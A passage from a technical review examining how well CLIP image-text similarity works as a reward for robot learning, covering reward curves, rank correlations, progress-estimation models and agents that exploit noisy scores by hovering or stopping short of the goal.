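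They also disagree about the cause. Fu and colleagues mainly blame the difference between the model's training images and the simulator. Ma and colleagues point to the training method, which matches still images with captions and ignores the order of events in a video. Simulator graphics are probably not the whole explanation, because CLIP also did poorly on the kitchen clips, which show real cabinets and microwaves. A difference in images could still contribute, since footage from a head-mounted camera, with hands in the way and objects half out of view, is also unlike most captioned photographs.

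### Weaknesses of the evidence

Most of the curves cover one attempt per task. Five of the six papers rely on Meta-World, and together they cover only six of its fifty tasks. The evidence from real footage comes from a single paper, which has no physical measure of progress.

Readers also have to rely on judgements made by eye, which can differ. Fu et al. and Zhou et al. both plotted LIV along an expert trajectory for the same button task, and Zhou et al. built their experiments on Fu et al.'s code. Fu et al. describe a score that partly follows the task, while Zhou et al. describe one that fails to show the overall trend. Fu et al. report that the retrained version generally gives higher rewards closer to the goal, but Zhou et al. still find it unsatisfactory. The trajectories may not be identical, but a stated correlation with progress would have made the two accounts easier to compare.

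Luu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their own feedback source, Gemini. They asked it to rate frames along the expert trajectories ten times and compared the clear ratings, good or bad, with actual success. The ratings were right about 90% of the time in Sweep Into, 65% in Drawer Open and 67% in Soccer. The paper describes CLIP's curves on these tasks only in words, so readers can't tell how far CLIP fell behind Gemini.

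All six papers propose a competing reward, which gives their authors a reason to choose examples where CLIP looks bad. The comparisons are often uneven too. Ma and colleagues used videos on which LIV succeeds, and Wang and colleagues averaged several trained models. Zhou and colleagues compared raw CLIP with a filtered score that also uses images of the start and goal. Zhang and colleagues published steadily rising curves. These are not plain CLIP scores, so they don't offset the negative results, but they suggest that the choice of task matters.

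The graphs would be more informative with a simple control curve that scores the same frames against an unrelated sentence. If both curves rise, the score is responding to something other than the goal. Ma and colleagues ran a similar check on R3M, a robot vision model whose reward tends to increase with any visible change, by using the reward to plan actions in FrankaKitchen. The robot succeeded in 8.8% of trials with the correct sentences and 12.1% with random ones. A reward like that could rise along an expert trajectory without depending on the sentence.

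Even a perfect curve along an expert trajectory would not show whether a state that experts avoid, such as the gripper blocking the camera, scores higher than success.

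## Scores at known stages of completion and rank correlations

Readers have to judge a curve from a single expert attempt largely by eye. Frames from known stages of a task allow a stricter test, because anyone can count how often the score puts them in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in March 2026, before training agents on Reward-Zero, their CLIP-based reward.

### Six episodes in ManiSkill

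The test uses six successful episodes from the ManiSkill simulator. Two show a robot opening a cabinet drawer. Three others show a robot pushing a cube, stacking one cube on another, and inserting a peg into a hole, and the last shows a four-legged robot walking to a target. From each episode, Zhang and colleagues took the frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion and scored them against a sentence such as "The peg is fully inserted into the hole". The four frames give three forward steps per episode, or 18 in total. A step counts as correct if it earns a reward above 0.001.

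The score rose on 13 of the 18 steps. The last frame scored higher than the first in all six episodes, but the score rose at every step in only two.

These numbers are consistent with a score that separates finished scenes from untouched ones better than it orders the states in between, and also with one that rises steadily with some noise. If the score rises by 0.01 per step on average and the noise is about as large, neighbouring frames will often be ranked in the wrong order, but the last frame will usually still score higher than the first, because the total rise is 0.03. Zhang and colleagues call the start-to-finish comparison "jump detection", but a score that rises steadily passes it as easily as one that stays flat and then jumps.

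Each of the four remaining episodes had at least one step where the score failed to rise, so the errors were not confined to one difficult task. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of drawer opening and the walking robot as reliably monotonic, because those two tasks account for three episodes and the score rose throughout in only two.

### What subtracting the first frame does

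Reward-Zero combines the CLIP score with a penalty for looking like the first frame of the episode, $o_0$:

$$
\Phi(o_t) = 0.7\,\mathrm{sim}(o_t, l) - 0.3\,\mathrm{sim}(o_t, o_0)
$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The penalty is always largest at the first frame, which gives every later frame a head start. These invented numbers show the effect.

| Completion | CLIP score | Similarity to first frame | Reward-Zero score |
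|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 1.00 | −0.118 |
| 33% | 0.26 | 0.96 | −0.106 |
| 66% | 0.25 | 0.94 | −0.107 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.93 | −0.104 |

In this episode the CLIP score falls by 0.01, but Reward-Zero's score rises from start to finish and on two of the three steps. The final frame's similarity to the first is 0.93, so Reward-Zero's score would still rise from start to finish unless the CLIP score fell by almost 0.03. Few manipulation tasks change the CLIP score by much more than 0.03.

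A fairer baseline for the published results is therefore a score that always ranks the first frame lowest and orders the rest at random. The table compares Reward-Zero with the average result of such a score and with a completely random ordering of the frames.

| Result | Random order | First frame lowest, rest random | Reward-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that rise, out of 18 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Finish above start, out of 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
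| Rise at every step, out of 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

Reward-Zero clearly beats random order, but a score that only distinguished the first frame from the others would also get 13 or more steps right in over a third of repeats. The test therefore gives little evidence either way on whether comparing the image with the sentence helped to order the frames. Scoring the same 24 frames without the subtraction would help to settle this, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

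The sample also has only six episodes. A score that rises from start to finish in 70% of episodes would do so in all six about 12% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues included the subtraction to strengthen the reward for moving away from the starting state. This may well help an agent, which always begins there, but it also rewards changes unrelated to the goal. For example, an arm that knocks the cube off the table makes the scene look less like the first frame.

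A different method in the same test provides some evidence that the start and finish differ in content. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can describe images, write a caption for each frame without seeing the goal. A text model then measured how similar each caption was to the goal sentence. Although this method subtracts nothing, it scored the finish above the start in all six episodes. It got 12 of the 18 steps right, one fewer than Reward-Zero, and its score rose throughout one episode. But the captions were unreliable. Some described a peg as "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table.

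### Small objects and large patches

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker curves to the size of the objects. The peg is about 2 cm across, or roughly 7 pixels in CLIP's input image, so it fits inside a single 32-pixel patch of ViT-B/32. Pushing the peg a little further into the hole may change only one of the 49 patch vectors that the encoder starts from, and only slightly.

An opening drawer changes the cabinet's outline across several patches, and a walking robot moves through the picture. These visible changes fit the larger score changes the paper reports for those tasks.

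The argument explains why the signal may be weak, but it doesn't prove that CLIP loses the information, because every pixel in a patch still affects that patch's vector. Zhang and colleagues suggest using ViT-B/16, an encoder with 16-pixel patches, for fine work but report no results with one. A 7-pixel peg can still fit inside a 16-pixel patch. Moving the camera closer would test the explanation more directly, since the peg would cover more pixels while the task stayed the same.

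Subtracting the first frame also complicates comparisons between tasks. A larger visible change lowers the similarity to the first frame more, which raises the score whatever the sentence describes. This probably affects the walking robot's score. Its goal sentence is "The quadruped robot is at the target position", so CLIP would have to locate the target in the picture. The score would rise in the same way if the robot simply looked less and less like it did in the first frame.

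The camera also affects whether a task produces a large visible change. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate how complete a task was in each frame of a video. On a real two-armed robot filmed from above, its estimates for opening a drawer had a correlation of only 0.09 with frame order, compared with 0.73 for handing over a banana. They attribute this to the low resolution of the overhead view. Drawer opening, an easy case in ManiSkill, is therefore hard here, and limited resolution also affects models other than CLIP.

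### Spearman correlation and value-order correlation

Counting correct steps works for four frames, but for whole videos researchers usually report a rank correlation. Zhang and colleagues list rank correlation among their measures but publish no values for it.

Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank, from lowest to highest, and compares the ranks with the correct order. If no two scores are equal, it is

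$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

where $n$ is the number of frames and $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its correct position. Take five frames with scores of 0.22, 0.25, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.23. Their ranks are 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, while the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The squared differences are 1, 9, 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 18, so $\rho = 1 - 108/120 = 0.1$.

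Ma, Hejna and colleagues coined the term "value-order correlation" for the rank correlation between a model's estimates and the time order of the frames in an expert video. OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models on this task, measures it with Spearman correlation, where 1 means perfect order, 0 random order and −1 reversed order. The value-order correlation for the five frames above is also 0.1.

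Neither measure takes account of how much the score changes:

| Scores in five successive frames | Shape | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 | Steady rise | 1.0 |
| 0.2200, 0.2201, 0.2202, 0.2203, 0.2600 | Plateau with a slight tilt, then a jump | 1.0 |
| 0.2202, 0.2200, 0.2203, 0.2201, 0.2600 | Plateau with a slight wobble, then a jump | 0.5 |
| 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.26, 0.25 | Rise, then a drop at the finish | 0.9 |
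| 0.22, 0.25, 0.21, 0.24, 0.23 | Spurious fluctuation | 0.1 |

The tilted plateau has a perfect rank correlation, although nearly all of its rise comes in the last step. Changing its scores by 0.0003 or less can halve that correlation. A drop just before success, which could teach an agent to stop short, lowers the correlation by only 0.1. Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is a partial remedy and gives the tilted plateau about 0.71. The 0.001 threshold in Reward-Zero's test is another, since the tilted plateau would fail the test at three of its four steps.

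*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of an erratic curve with a high rank correlation. The paper tests several ways of measuring progress on 700 successful attempts, chosen because the robot advanced steadily and never had to recover from a mistake. Measurements based on ImageBind, a general-purpose embedding model related to CLIP, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.957, but the paper describes their curves as oscillating, with sudden spikes and drops.

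The figure of 0.957 is also weak evidence about CLIP-style scoring, because the method uses no goal sentence. It embeds progressively longer openings of a video, up to nearly the whole video, and measures the distance from each to the embedding of the complete video. Longer openings share more with the complete video, so the distance tends to shrink regardless of how well the embeddings capture the task.

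Fei and colleagues also compared each frame's pixels with those of the last frame. On long tasks with several parts, this measure tended to rise sharply only in the last few frames. Critics attribute the same pattern to CLIP, but this measure uses no captions. The Spearman correlation was 0.125.

### Time order is not always progress

Value-order correlation treats elapsed time as progress, so a model can score well by working out which frame came later. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues showed Gemini the frames in their original order, its progress estimates tended to rise steadily whether the attempt had succeeded or failed. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore shuffles the frames and tells the model only which one came first. With this change, the results differed noticeably between successes and failures.

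*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in a model trained to predict progress from video. Giving the model the position of every frame, instead of only the first, raised its Spearman correlation on new successful videos from 0.79 to 0.85. However, its correlation for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

A good score should sometimes fall during a task. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) shows an expert that first moves away from an object and then comes back to close it. The paper's model, which learned from the simulator's rewards, gives lower scores during the detour. This drop would reduce the value-order correlation even though it is appropriate, and a model trained to match the time order would reward an agent for copying the detour. Wiping and stirring are also a problem because their frames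 repeat and have no unique order.

### LIV in two larger comparisons

Ma, Hejna and colleagues compared GVL with LIV on 1,000 videos, 20 from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many robots and laboratories. When the goal was given as a sentence, the order of LIV's scores was essentially random. GVL's correlations on the same datasets were mostly high, so the videos did contain visible progress.

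LIV did better on datasets without written instructions, but the goal there was the last frame of the video, so it only had to recognise similar pictures.

*ReWiND* compares LIV with other models on 17 Meta-World tasks, using five successful attempts at each. For a separate test, Zhang, Luo and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts and checked whether each model's average reward ranked them in that order. Both columns in the table show Spearman correlations.

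| Model | What it is | Order of frames in successful attempts | Order of failed, near and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | CLIP with further training on kitchen videos | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| LIV, fine-tuned | LIV trained on 100 Meta-World demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| RoboCLIP | A video-text model named S3D | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GVL | Gemini, prompted with shuffled frames | 0.57 | 0.32 |
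| Video-Language Critic | A video-text model trained to give rising scores | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND | A model trained to predict progress | 0.79 | 0.82 |

LIV's scores had no overall relation to time and tended to be higher for failures than for successes. Rewording the instructions made no real difference, as LIV's average correlation was 0.03 with four phrasings of each instruction. RoboCLIP's result is not further evidence about CLIP because, despite its name, RoboCLIP uses a different model trained on instructional videos.

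An average rank correlation near zero could mean that the scores are noisy in every task, or that they rise in some tasks and fall in others. The goal sentences are instructions, such as "close the door", rather than descriptions of a finished state.

*Video-Language Critic* (2024) shows why the last column matters. Its training encourages scores to rise over a successful attempt, and in this comparison they mostly did, but the model also tended to rank failed attempts above successful ones. Most early attempts in reinforcement learning are failures, so a model whose scores track progress only within successful attempts may give poor guidance early in training, when the agent most needs it.

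Neither comparison includes plain CLIP. The rank correlations show that a close relative of CLIP fails in large-scale tests, but direct evidence about CLIP still comes from a handful of tasks.

### Single frames and whole videos

GVL and ReWiND process several frames together, whereas CLIP and LIV score one frame at a time. This difference also matters for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues gave it single frames from one robot dataset, its average value-order correlation was −0.08, compared with 0.74 when it received the whole shuffled set. Although the result is for a 2024 model, it suggests that part of LIV's disadvantage came from scoring each frame alone.

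*VITA* similarly states in its abstract that frozen representations limit a model's ability to reason about time. To address this, the method updates a small added module as it processes the video.

A single moment can still contain enough information to put frames in order. Krack and colleagues' model sees two camera views of the current state and no earlier frames. It uses DINOv3, an image encoder not trained on robot rewards, and keeps it fixed while a small network on top learns from the simulator's rewards. They evaluated the model with Kendall's tau, which reflects how many pairs of frames are in the right order; without ties, a value of 0.5 means three quarters of them are. Tau was 0.94 on expert attempts at familiar tasks and 0.72 on closing a drawer, a task not seen in training.

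This approach has several advantages over the plain CLIP score. It learns from true rewards, has one of its cameras on the gripper, uses 512 by 512 pixel images, and keeps a separate vector for each patch instead of one for the whole image. The comparison shows that a model can recover detailed progress from still images, but with so many differences it doesn't isolate any single weakness of CLIP.

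The model was much worse at ordering frames from random behaviour, even though its training data included some. An untrained arm rarely changes the state of the task much, so neighbouring frames differ very little in reward. This is another reason that results on expert videos overstate how well the model orders frames.

### How progress models compare in 2026

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues presented the newest broad comparison, *ROBOMETER*, in July 2026. Their model, Robometer, starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers questions about images. They trained it on more than a million videos from people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Robometer learns both to estimate progress in each frame and to choose the better of two attempts.

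The results below come from new scenes recorded at three institutions. Liang and colleagues call their first measure VOC, the usual abbreviation for value-order correlation, but they compute it as a Pearson correlation, so it is not directly comparable with the rank correlations above.

| Model | Source of its progress estimates | Pearson correlation with progress | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's tau) |
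|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC | Training on changes in progress | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GVL | Prompting a general model | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | A general model, without robot training | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND | Training on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboDopamine | Training on progress, plus a goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward-8B | Training on progress grades from 1 to 5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | Training on progress and comparisons | 0.94 | 0.64 |

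Large models trained extensively on progress now clearly beat general models that are only prompted. Training on progress is not enough by itself, as VLAC's result shows. ReWiND ranked attempts well on Meta-World but had almost no ability to rank them in the new scenes, even after Liang and colleagues retrained it on their own data. Results from different papers are hard to compare because they depend so much on the choice of videos.

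The two columns also measure different abilities. Robometer is trained to predict the fraction of time elapsed in successful videos, which is close to what the correlation measures. Its high correlation shows that it can also do this in new scenes, but not that its rewards will be correct when a robot fails. When trained on RoboReward's smaller dataset, Robometer reached a correlation of 0.93. Training on the full dataset raised the correlation by only 0.01, but raised Kendall's tau for ranking attempts from 0.55 to 0.64.

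This comparison includes neither plain CLIP nor LIV, so it doesn't directly measure how far the CLIP score now trails the best alternative. LIV had no useful correlation in either earlier comparison, and GVL, which beat it in both, is near the bottom of this one.

Even the best progress models can give failed attempts too much reward. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rewards that several models gave to one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. An attempt earned a point each time the model's progress estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt earned 97% as many points as the successful one with GVL, 88% with Robometer, 84% with RoboDopamine and 50% with the paper's own model, which ignores uncertain estimates. The comparison covers only one pair of videos, and a tiny new high earns as much as a large one, so noise can add to the total.

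Yang and colleagues also used Robometer's rewards to train a real two-armed robot. After 90 practice attempts at handing over an object, the robot succeeded in 5 of 30 trials. When it was rewarded only for success, it succeeded in 14 of 30.

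## What agents do when they are trained on the score

An agent trained on the CLIP score maximises its total score over a whole attempt, and never finishing the task can give a higher total. As an invented example, suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps, an ordinary unfinished frame scores 0.24 and the finished task scores 0.28, but one unfinished position scores 0.26 because of a spurious fluctuation.

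| Behaviour | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hover at the spurious position | 10 steps at 0.24, 90 steps at 0.26 | 25.8 |
| Solve the task slowly | 80 steps at 0.24, 20 steps at 0.28 | 24.8 |

An agent gets more total reward from hovering than from finishing the task slowly, even though the finished task has the highest score of any frame. Finishing gives more reward if the agent takes fewer than 55 steps. But an agent's first successes are usually slower than that, so training at that stage pushes it back towards hovering.

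The problem gets worse if the attempt ends on success, as it does in many environments. The slow solver would then stop collecting reward at step 81 with a total of about 19.5, and finishing faster or slower would not raise that total to 25.8.

### Rewarding the change in the score

One remedy is a potential-based reward. If $\Phi_t$ is the CLIP score at step $t$, the agent receives the change $\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$ instead of the score itself. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the scores in between cancel:

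$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\bigr) = \Phi_T - \Phi_0
$$

Hovering now earns 0.26 − 0.24 = 0.02 and solving the task earns 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04, which reverses the ranking in favor of solving the task. Waiting at the spurious position adds no reward.

This calculation counts later rewards in full, but most algorithms discount them. The hovering agent gets its 0.02 at step 11, while the solving agent gets its 0.04 at step 81. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the value Fu and colleagues use, the two gains are worth 0.0181 and 0.0179, so hovering again earns slightly more. With 0.95, which Rocamonde and colleagues chose for their humanoid, hovering earns 18 times as much. Building the discount into the reward, as $\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$, fixes this. The total again depends only on the first and last scores, and solving earns more if the attempts are equally long.

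No version of this reward can correct a wrong ranking. If the spurious position scored 0.29, hovering there would earn more than solving the task, whether the reward was the score itself or its change at each step. Where the score is flat, the change is zero, so the agent still gets no guidance. Noise also matters more when the reward is the change. A rise of 0.04 spread evenly over 80 steps adds only 0.0005 per step, and a fluctuation of 0.01 would be 20 times as large.

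### Robot arms that stop short

Fu and colleagues traced the gripper's path for trained agents in two Meta-World tasks. In the door-opening task, the gripper went to where it would be after opening the door, but never touched the handle, and the door stayed shut. In the window-closing task, it moved close to the window and stopped, again without touching the handle.

The door agent's behaviour resembles the hovering in the invented example. With the arm in its final position, part of the image already looks like the end of a successful attempt. But the paths alone don't show whether the agent found a misleadingly high score or failed to discover the handle. Comparing the score of its final frame with the score of an open door would help distinguish the two explanations.

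In another experiment, they found misleadingly high scores. They scored 50 attempts each by an expert, a random policy and a partly trained policy that never completed the task. The partly trained policy's scores overlapped heavily with the expert's, and some of its frames scored at least as high as the expert's successful final state. A potential-based reward would not help an agent that stopped at one of those frames.

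These experiments use LIV by default, so they are only indirect evidence about plain CLIP. Fu and colleagues also describe the door and window agents inconsistently, in one place as trained on similarity alone and in another as trained on similarity plus a sparse reward for success. Agents trained with both rewards closed the window in 60% of training runs, so if the pictured window agent had both, its failure was not typical.

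With similarity as the only reward, agents failed all ten tasks in every run, including closing a drawer, which agents with only the sparse reward succeeded at every time. Goal-baseline regularization made no difference. The table shows the results of adding similarity to the sparse reward in Fu and colleagues' experiments, as percentages of five training runs per task.

| Task | Sparse reward only | With CLIP | With LIV | With LIV and relay |
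|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Open a door | 50 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Close a window | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Open a window | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Reach a position | 60 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 37 | 38 | 28 | 54 |

Adding the CLIP score raised the average by only one percentage point, or half a run out of 50. LIV lowered the average, although its further training was meant to make it a better reward.

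The last column separates the effect of the reward from that of exploration, meaning how the agent comes across new states. In relay training, a second agent that receives only the sparse reward takes turns with the first at controlling the arm, and both learn from the combined experience. The first agent's reward is the same as in the previous column, but its success at opening the door rises from 0 to 80%. LIV's similarity scores had therefore kept the agent away from the experience it needed, rather than making the task unlearnable.

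However, the relay result doesn't show that the similarity scores were useful, because Fu and colleagues don't report a comparison with relay training on the sparse reward alone. They also found that a large weight on the similarity term usually led to poor results, because it distracted the agent from the reward for success.

### Seven tasks with the same learning settings

Wang and colleagues trained agents on plain CLIP scores in seven tasks, with five runs per task. The agents solved only CartPole. They failed at the three Meta-World tasks whose noisy curves Wang and colleagues had plotted, and at folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it.

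These failures are harder to attribute to exploration. The learning settings were the same for every reward, and agents trained on the reward Wang and colleagues propose learned the tasks. The gripper started near the object in the Meta-World tasks, and two of the other tasks need little exploration. In one, the agent moves the glass along a single line, and in the other, it folds the cloth by choosing where to put a corner it already holds. Even so, agents trained on CLIP and the other baseline rewards either left the glass where it was or spilled much of the water.

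The arm was transparent in the Meta-World images, so an agent couldn't raise its score just by putting the arm where a successful attempt would leave it, as the door agent may have done. Even without that shortcut, the CLIP score was not a useful reward.

Identical settings can still favour one reward over another. Wang and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the reward for varied actions. Their own learned reward ranges from −1 to 1, while a CLIP score may change by only a few hundredths over a task. Unless the algorithm shrinks the bonus to match, these small changes may have little effect on what the agent does. Rescaling the CLIP score would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so.

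The success in CartPole fits the well-shaped curve that Rocamonde and colleagues found with the same goal sentence. However, Koussios and colleagues' agents failed at the task.

### More search with the same score

Ma and colleagues tested CLIP with a planner instead of a trained policy. In their Meta-World tests, which involve a drawer, a faucet and two mugs, the planner generates 200 sequences of 20 actions. A separate video model predicts the resulting images, and the planner picks the sequence whose last predicted image has the highest reward. In a stronger version, the planner repeats the search three times, focusing on the most promising sequences.

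With CLIP as the score, more search lowered the success rate from 18.2% to 14.7%. More search should help if the score correctly identifies which final images show success. Ma and colleagues conclude that the stronger planner exploited errors in the score by finding images that scored better but showed less success.

The drop is too small to be firm evidence. The 18.2% has a reported spread of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the drop. The lower figure could also reflect errors in the predicted images, but those errors can't be the whole explanation, because the same search worked better for several other rewards. For example, LIV's success rate rose from 29.7% to 34%.

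CLIP performed poorly here even with a potential-based reward, which Ma and colleagues used. Their planner considered only the last frame of each attempt, so earlier plateaus and fluctuations in the score could not affect its choices. The low success rate therefore suggests that CLIP often ranked the final images wrongly. Some of the successes may also have been luck, since random actions are enough to move the objects in this environment.

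In FrankaKitchen, the planner used the true simulator, so it didn't need predicted images. Each search also began with a fixed movement that brought the gripper close to the right object. CLIP's success rate was still zero. After further training on demonstrations from this kitchen, LIV reached 20% with the same planner, so the search could find solutions when the score favored them.

### A humanoid that holds poses

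The best results for plain CLIP come from a simulated humanoid. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps on each of eight poses, using one sentence per pose as the only source of reward. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and standing on one leg.

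An attempt lasted 100 steps and counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of them. One of the researchers judged 100 attempts per pose. Rocamonde and colleagues trained four agents for each pose but evaluated only the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. The 100% figures therefore measure how consistently the selected policy performed, not how often training succeeds. For these five poses, a policy with a very high CLIP score also did what the sentence described.

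Rocamonde and colleagues suggest different causes for the three failures. The simulated humanoid has round feet, so standing on one leg may be very hard or even impossible. If so, that failure is unrelated to CLIP. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP can't distinguish such small differences. Goal-baseline regularization did not help with any of them. Setting up the poses by hand and scoring the images would show whether CLIP scores crossed arms higher than ordinary standing. If it does, the agent's failure on that pose must have another cause.

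The humanoid's successes don't show that the score rises smoothly from standing to kneeling. An untrained humanoid soon falls over, so it probably passes through many low poses by chance. It can then learn from the higher-scoring ones, even if the score doesn't rise steadily from standing. A robot arm is much less likely to open a drawer by chance. Kneeling or doing the splits also changes the humanoid's outline far more than opening a drawer changes a cabinet's.

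The result for kneeling depended heavily on how the scene looked:

| Scene | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|
| Original colours and camera | 36% |
| More realistic colours, original camera | 91% |
| More realistic colours, fixed camera angled slightly down | 100% |

The original camera follows the humanoid, while the new one is fixed and has a better view. Rocamonde and colleagues consider the more realistic colours essential, but as in MountainCar, the test doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of visibility.

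The size of the CLIP model mattered even more. Of the four models tested, agents learned to kneel only with the largest, ViT-bigG-14. Their success rate was 100%, compared with zero for RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, with two training runs per model. The EPIC distance between the scores and human labels fell smoothly as model size increased, with no sudden change that would have predicted the jump in success.

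A likely reason is that EPIC distance summarises a whole set of images, while an agent seeks out the highest scores. A model can separate kneeling from other poses fairly well on average and still give its top score to a humanoid lying on its side. The choice of images could also hide such errors. Rocamonde and colleagues took them from an agent trained with the largest model, so the set may lack the poses that agents trained with the smaller models would seek out.

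Ma and colleagues tested a version of CLIP with the same type of image encoder as RN50, and agents trained on RN50's score did not learn to kneel. Their robot-arm planning results therefore don't show how well the largest CLIP models would do at manipulation.

### Why walking is hard to score

All eight humanoid tasks are poses that an agent can reach and hold. Walking has no final pose, because the legs repeat a cycle and the body has to travel. A single frame shows position but not motion, so the same image could show a humanoid walking forwards, walking backwards or standing still with one leg in front.

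Suppose the sentence is "a humanoid robot walking". A frame with the legs wide apart might score 0.28 because it looks like a typical photograph of someone walking. A frame with the legs together might score 0.24 because it looks like standing. A humanoid that spends equal time in the two poses as it walks would average about 0.26 per frame, while one that freezes in mid-stride would earn 0.28 per frame, so training on the score would reward holding the pose more than walking.

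A potential-based reward would not fix this, because each stride ends in the same pose it began in. The gains and losses cancel, so the total reward after ten strides is no higher than after none. A fixed camera could show that the humanoid has moved across the scene, but a camera that follows it removes much of that evidence.

Some locomotion tasks avoid the problem because they have an end state, such as the target the four-legged robot had to reach in the Reward-Zero test. A sentence about the target can be used to reward arrival, but it doesn't specify how the robot should walk. Rewarding the gait requires information from several frames. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest encoding videos instead of images for tasks that go beyond reaching a goal state.

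### Comparing the goal with other sentences

Some designers have kept CLIP but stopped using its raw score as the reward. Baumli and colleagues base their sparse reward on the probability of the goal sentence $l$:

$$
p_t = \frac{\exp(s_t(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(s_t(l')/\tau)}
$$

Here $s_t(l)$ is the similarity between the frame at time $t$ and sentence $l$, the sum covers the goal and a fixed set of other goals, and $\tau$ is a temperature. As soon as $p_t$ passes the threshold, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the attempt ends.

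If the goal scores 0.26, two other sentences score 0.24 each, and the temperature is 0.01, the goal's probability is about 0.79. If all three score 0.24, it is 0.33. A change in lighting that raises all three scores equally does not change the probability. Small fluctuations below the threshold earn nothing, so an agent gains no reward by hovering there.

Baumli and colleagues tested the method in Playhouse, a simulated home where an agent finds, lifts and moves objects, and on a simulated Android device where it opens apps. As agents earned more CLIP-based reward in training, they also earned more true reward on held-out goals. Some gap between the two rewards remained, but within the length of training they tried, the researchers saw no sign of agents raising the CLIP-based reward at the expense of the true one.

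Among models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents. For opening apps, text describing the result, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than an instruction such as "Open [app]".

These tasks suit the method well because opening an app changes most of the screen, and the other goals in the set describe visibly different screens. The comparison sentences would need more care for a drawer task. An image of a closed drawer probably matches "The drawer is opened" better than it matches a sentence about a window, so the goal could pass the threshold before the robot has done anything. The set would need a sentence about a closed drawer, and CLIP would have to distinguish the two states.

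With a threshold, the agent also gets no guidance before its first success, which is the main weakness of a sparse reward. Raising the threshold reduces false rewards but misses more real successes. A false reward is a serious error in this design because it gives the agent the full reward and ends the attempt.

ZeST, a method by Yuchen Cui and colleagues, keeps a dense reward and compares the goal with its opposite. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version based on CLIP ViT-B/32:

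$$
r_t = \bigl(f_I(o_t) - f_I(o_0)\bigr) \cdot \bigl(f_T(l) - f_T(l')\bigr)
$$

The first bracket is the change in the image vector since the first frame, $o_0$. The second is the difference between the vectors for the goal sentence and its opposite, such as opening and closing a microwave. The reward is high when the image vector has changed in the direction from the opposite sentence to the goal sentence.

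Multiplying out the formula shows that the first frame contributes the same amount at every step, so subtracting it makes each attempt start at zero without changing the shape of the curve. Any improvement in the shape must come from the opposite sentence, which cancels changes that affect both similarities equally. In Reward-Zero, however, the subtraction itself can make the curve rise.

Starting the reward at zero doesn't remove the incentive to hover either. In the opening example, subtracting 0.24 from every step still leaves hovering with a higher total reward (1.8) than solving the task (0.8). Adeniji and colleagues plotted the ZeST reward along expert attempts in RLBench, another robot simulator, together with rewards from two models trained on video. They found all three rewards very noisy and judged that training on them directly was unlikely to give stable results.

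They therefore used these rewards only for pretraining, in which the agent practises varied behaviour before learning a particular task. In their main experiments, they weighted a language-based reward at 0.1 and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states at 0.9 during pretraining. The agent then learned the task from a hand-written dense reward. Used this way, ZeST worked reasonably well on the one task they tried, picking up a cup.

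That result is weak evidence that the ZeST reward tracks progress, because useful pretraining may not require a meaningful goal. Adeniji and colleagues also pretrained agents with R3M, the robot vision model whose reward tends to increase with any visible change. Agents pretrained on snippets of Shakespeare later learned to pick up the cup about as well as agents pretrained on relevant instructions when there was no bonus for unfamiliar states, but the relevant instructions worked much better with the bonus.

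## Retraining the model with a different objective

Retraining CLIP can test whether its training objective is the reason its similarity score follows task progress so poorly. Ma and colleagues came closest to a causal test when they developed LIV. They trained copies of one model further, with the same starting weights, robot data and training settings. Some copies used CLIP's contrastive loss, and others used an objective that also teaches the model how far each frame is from the end of the task.

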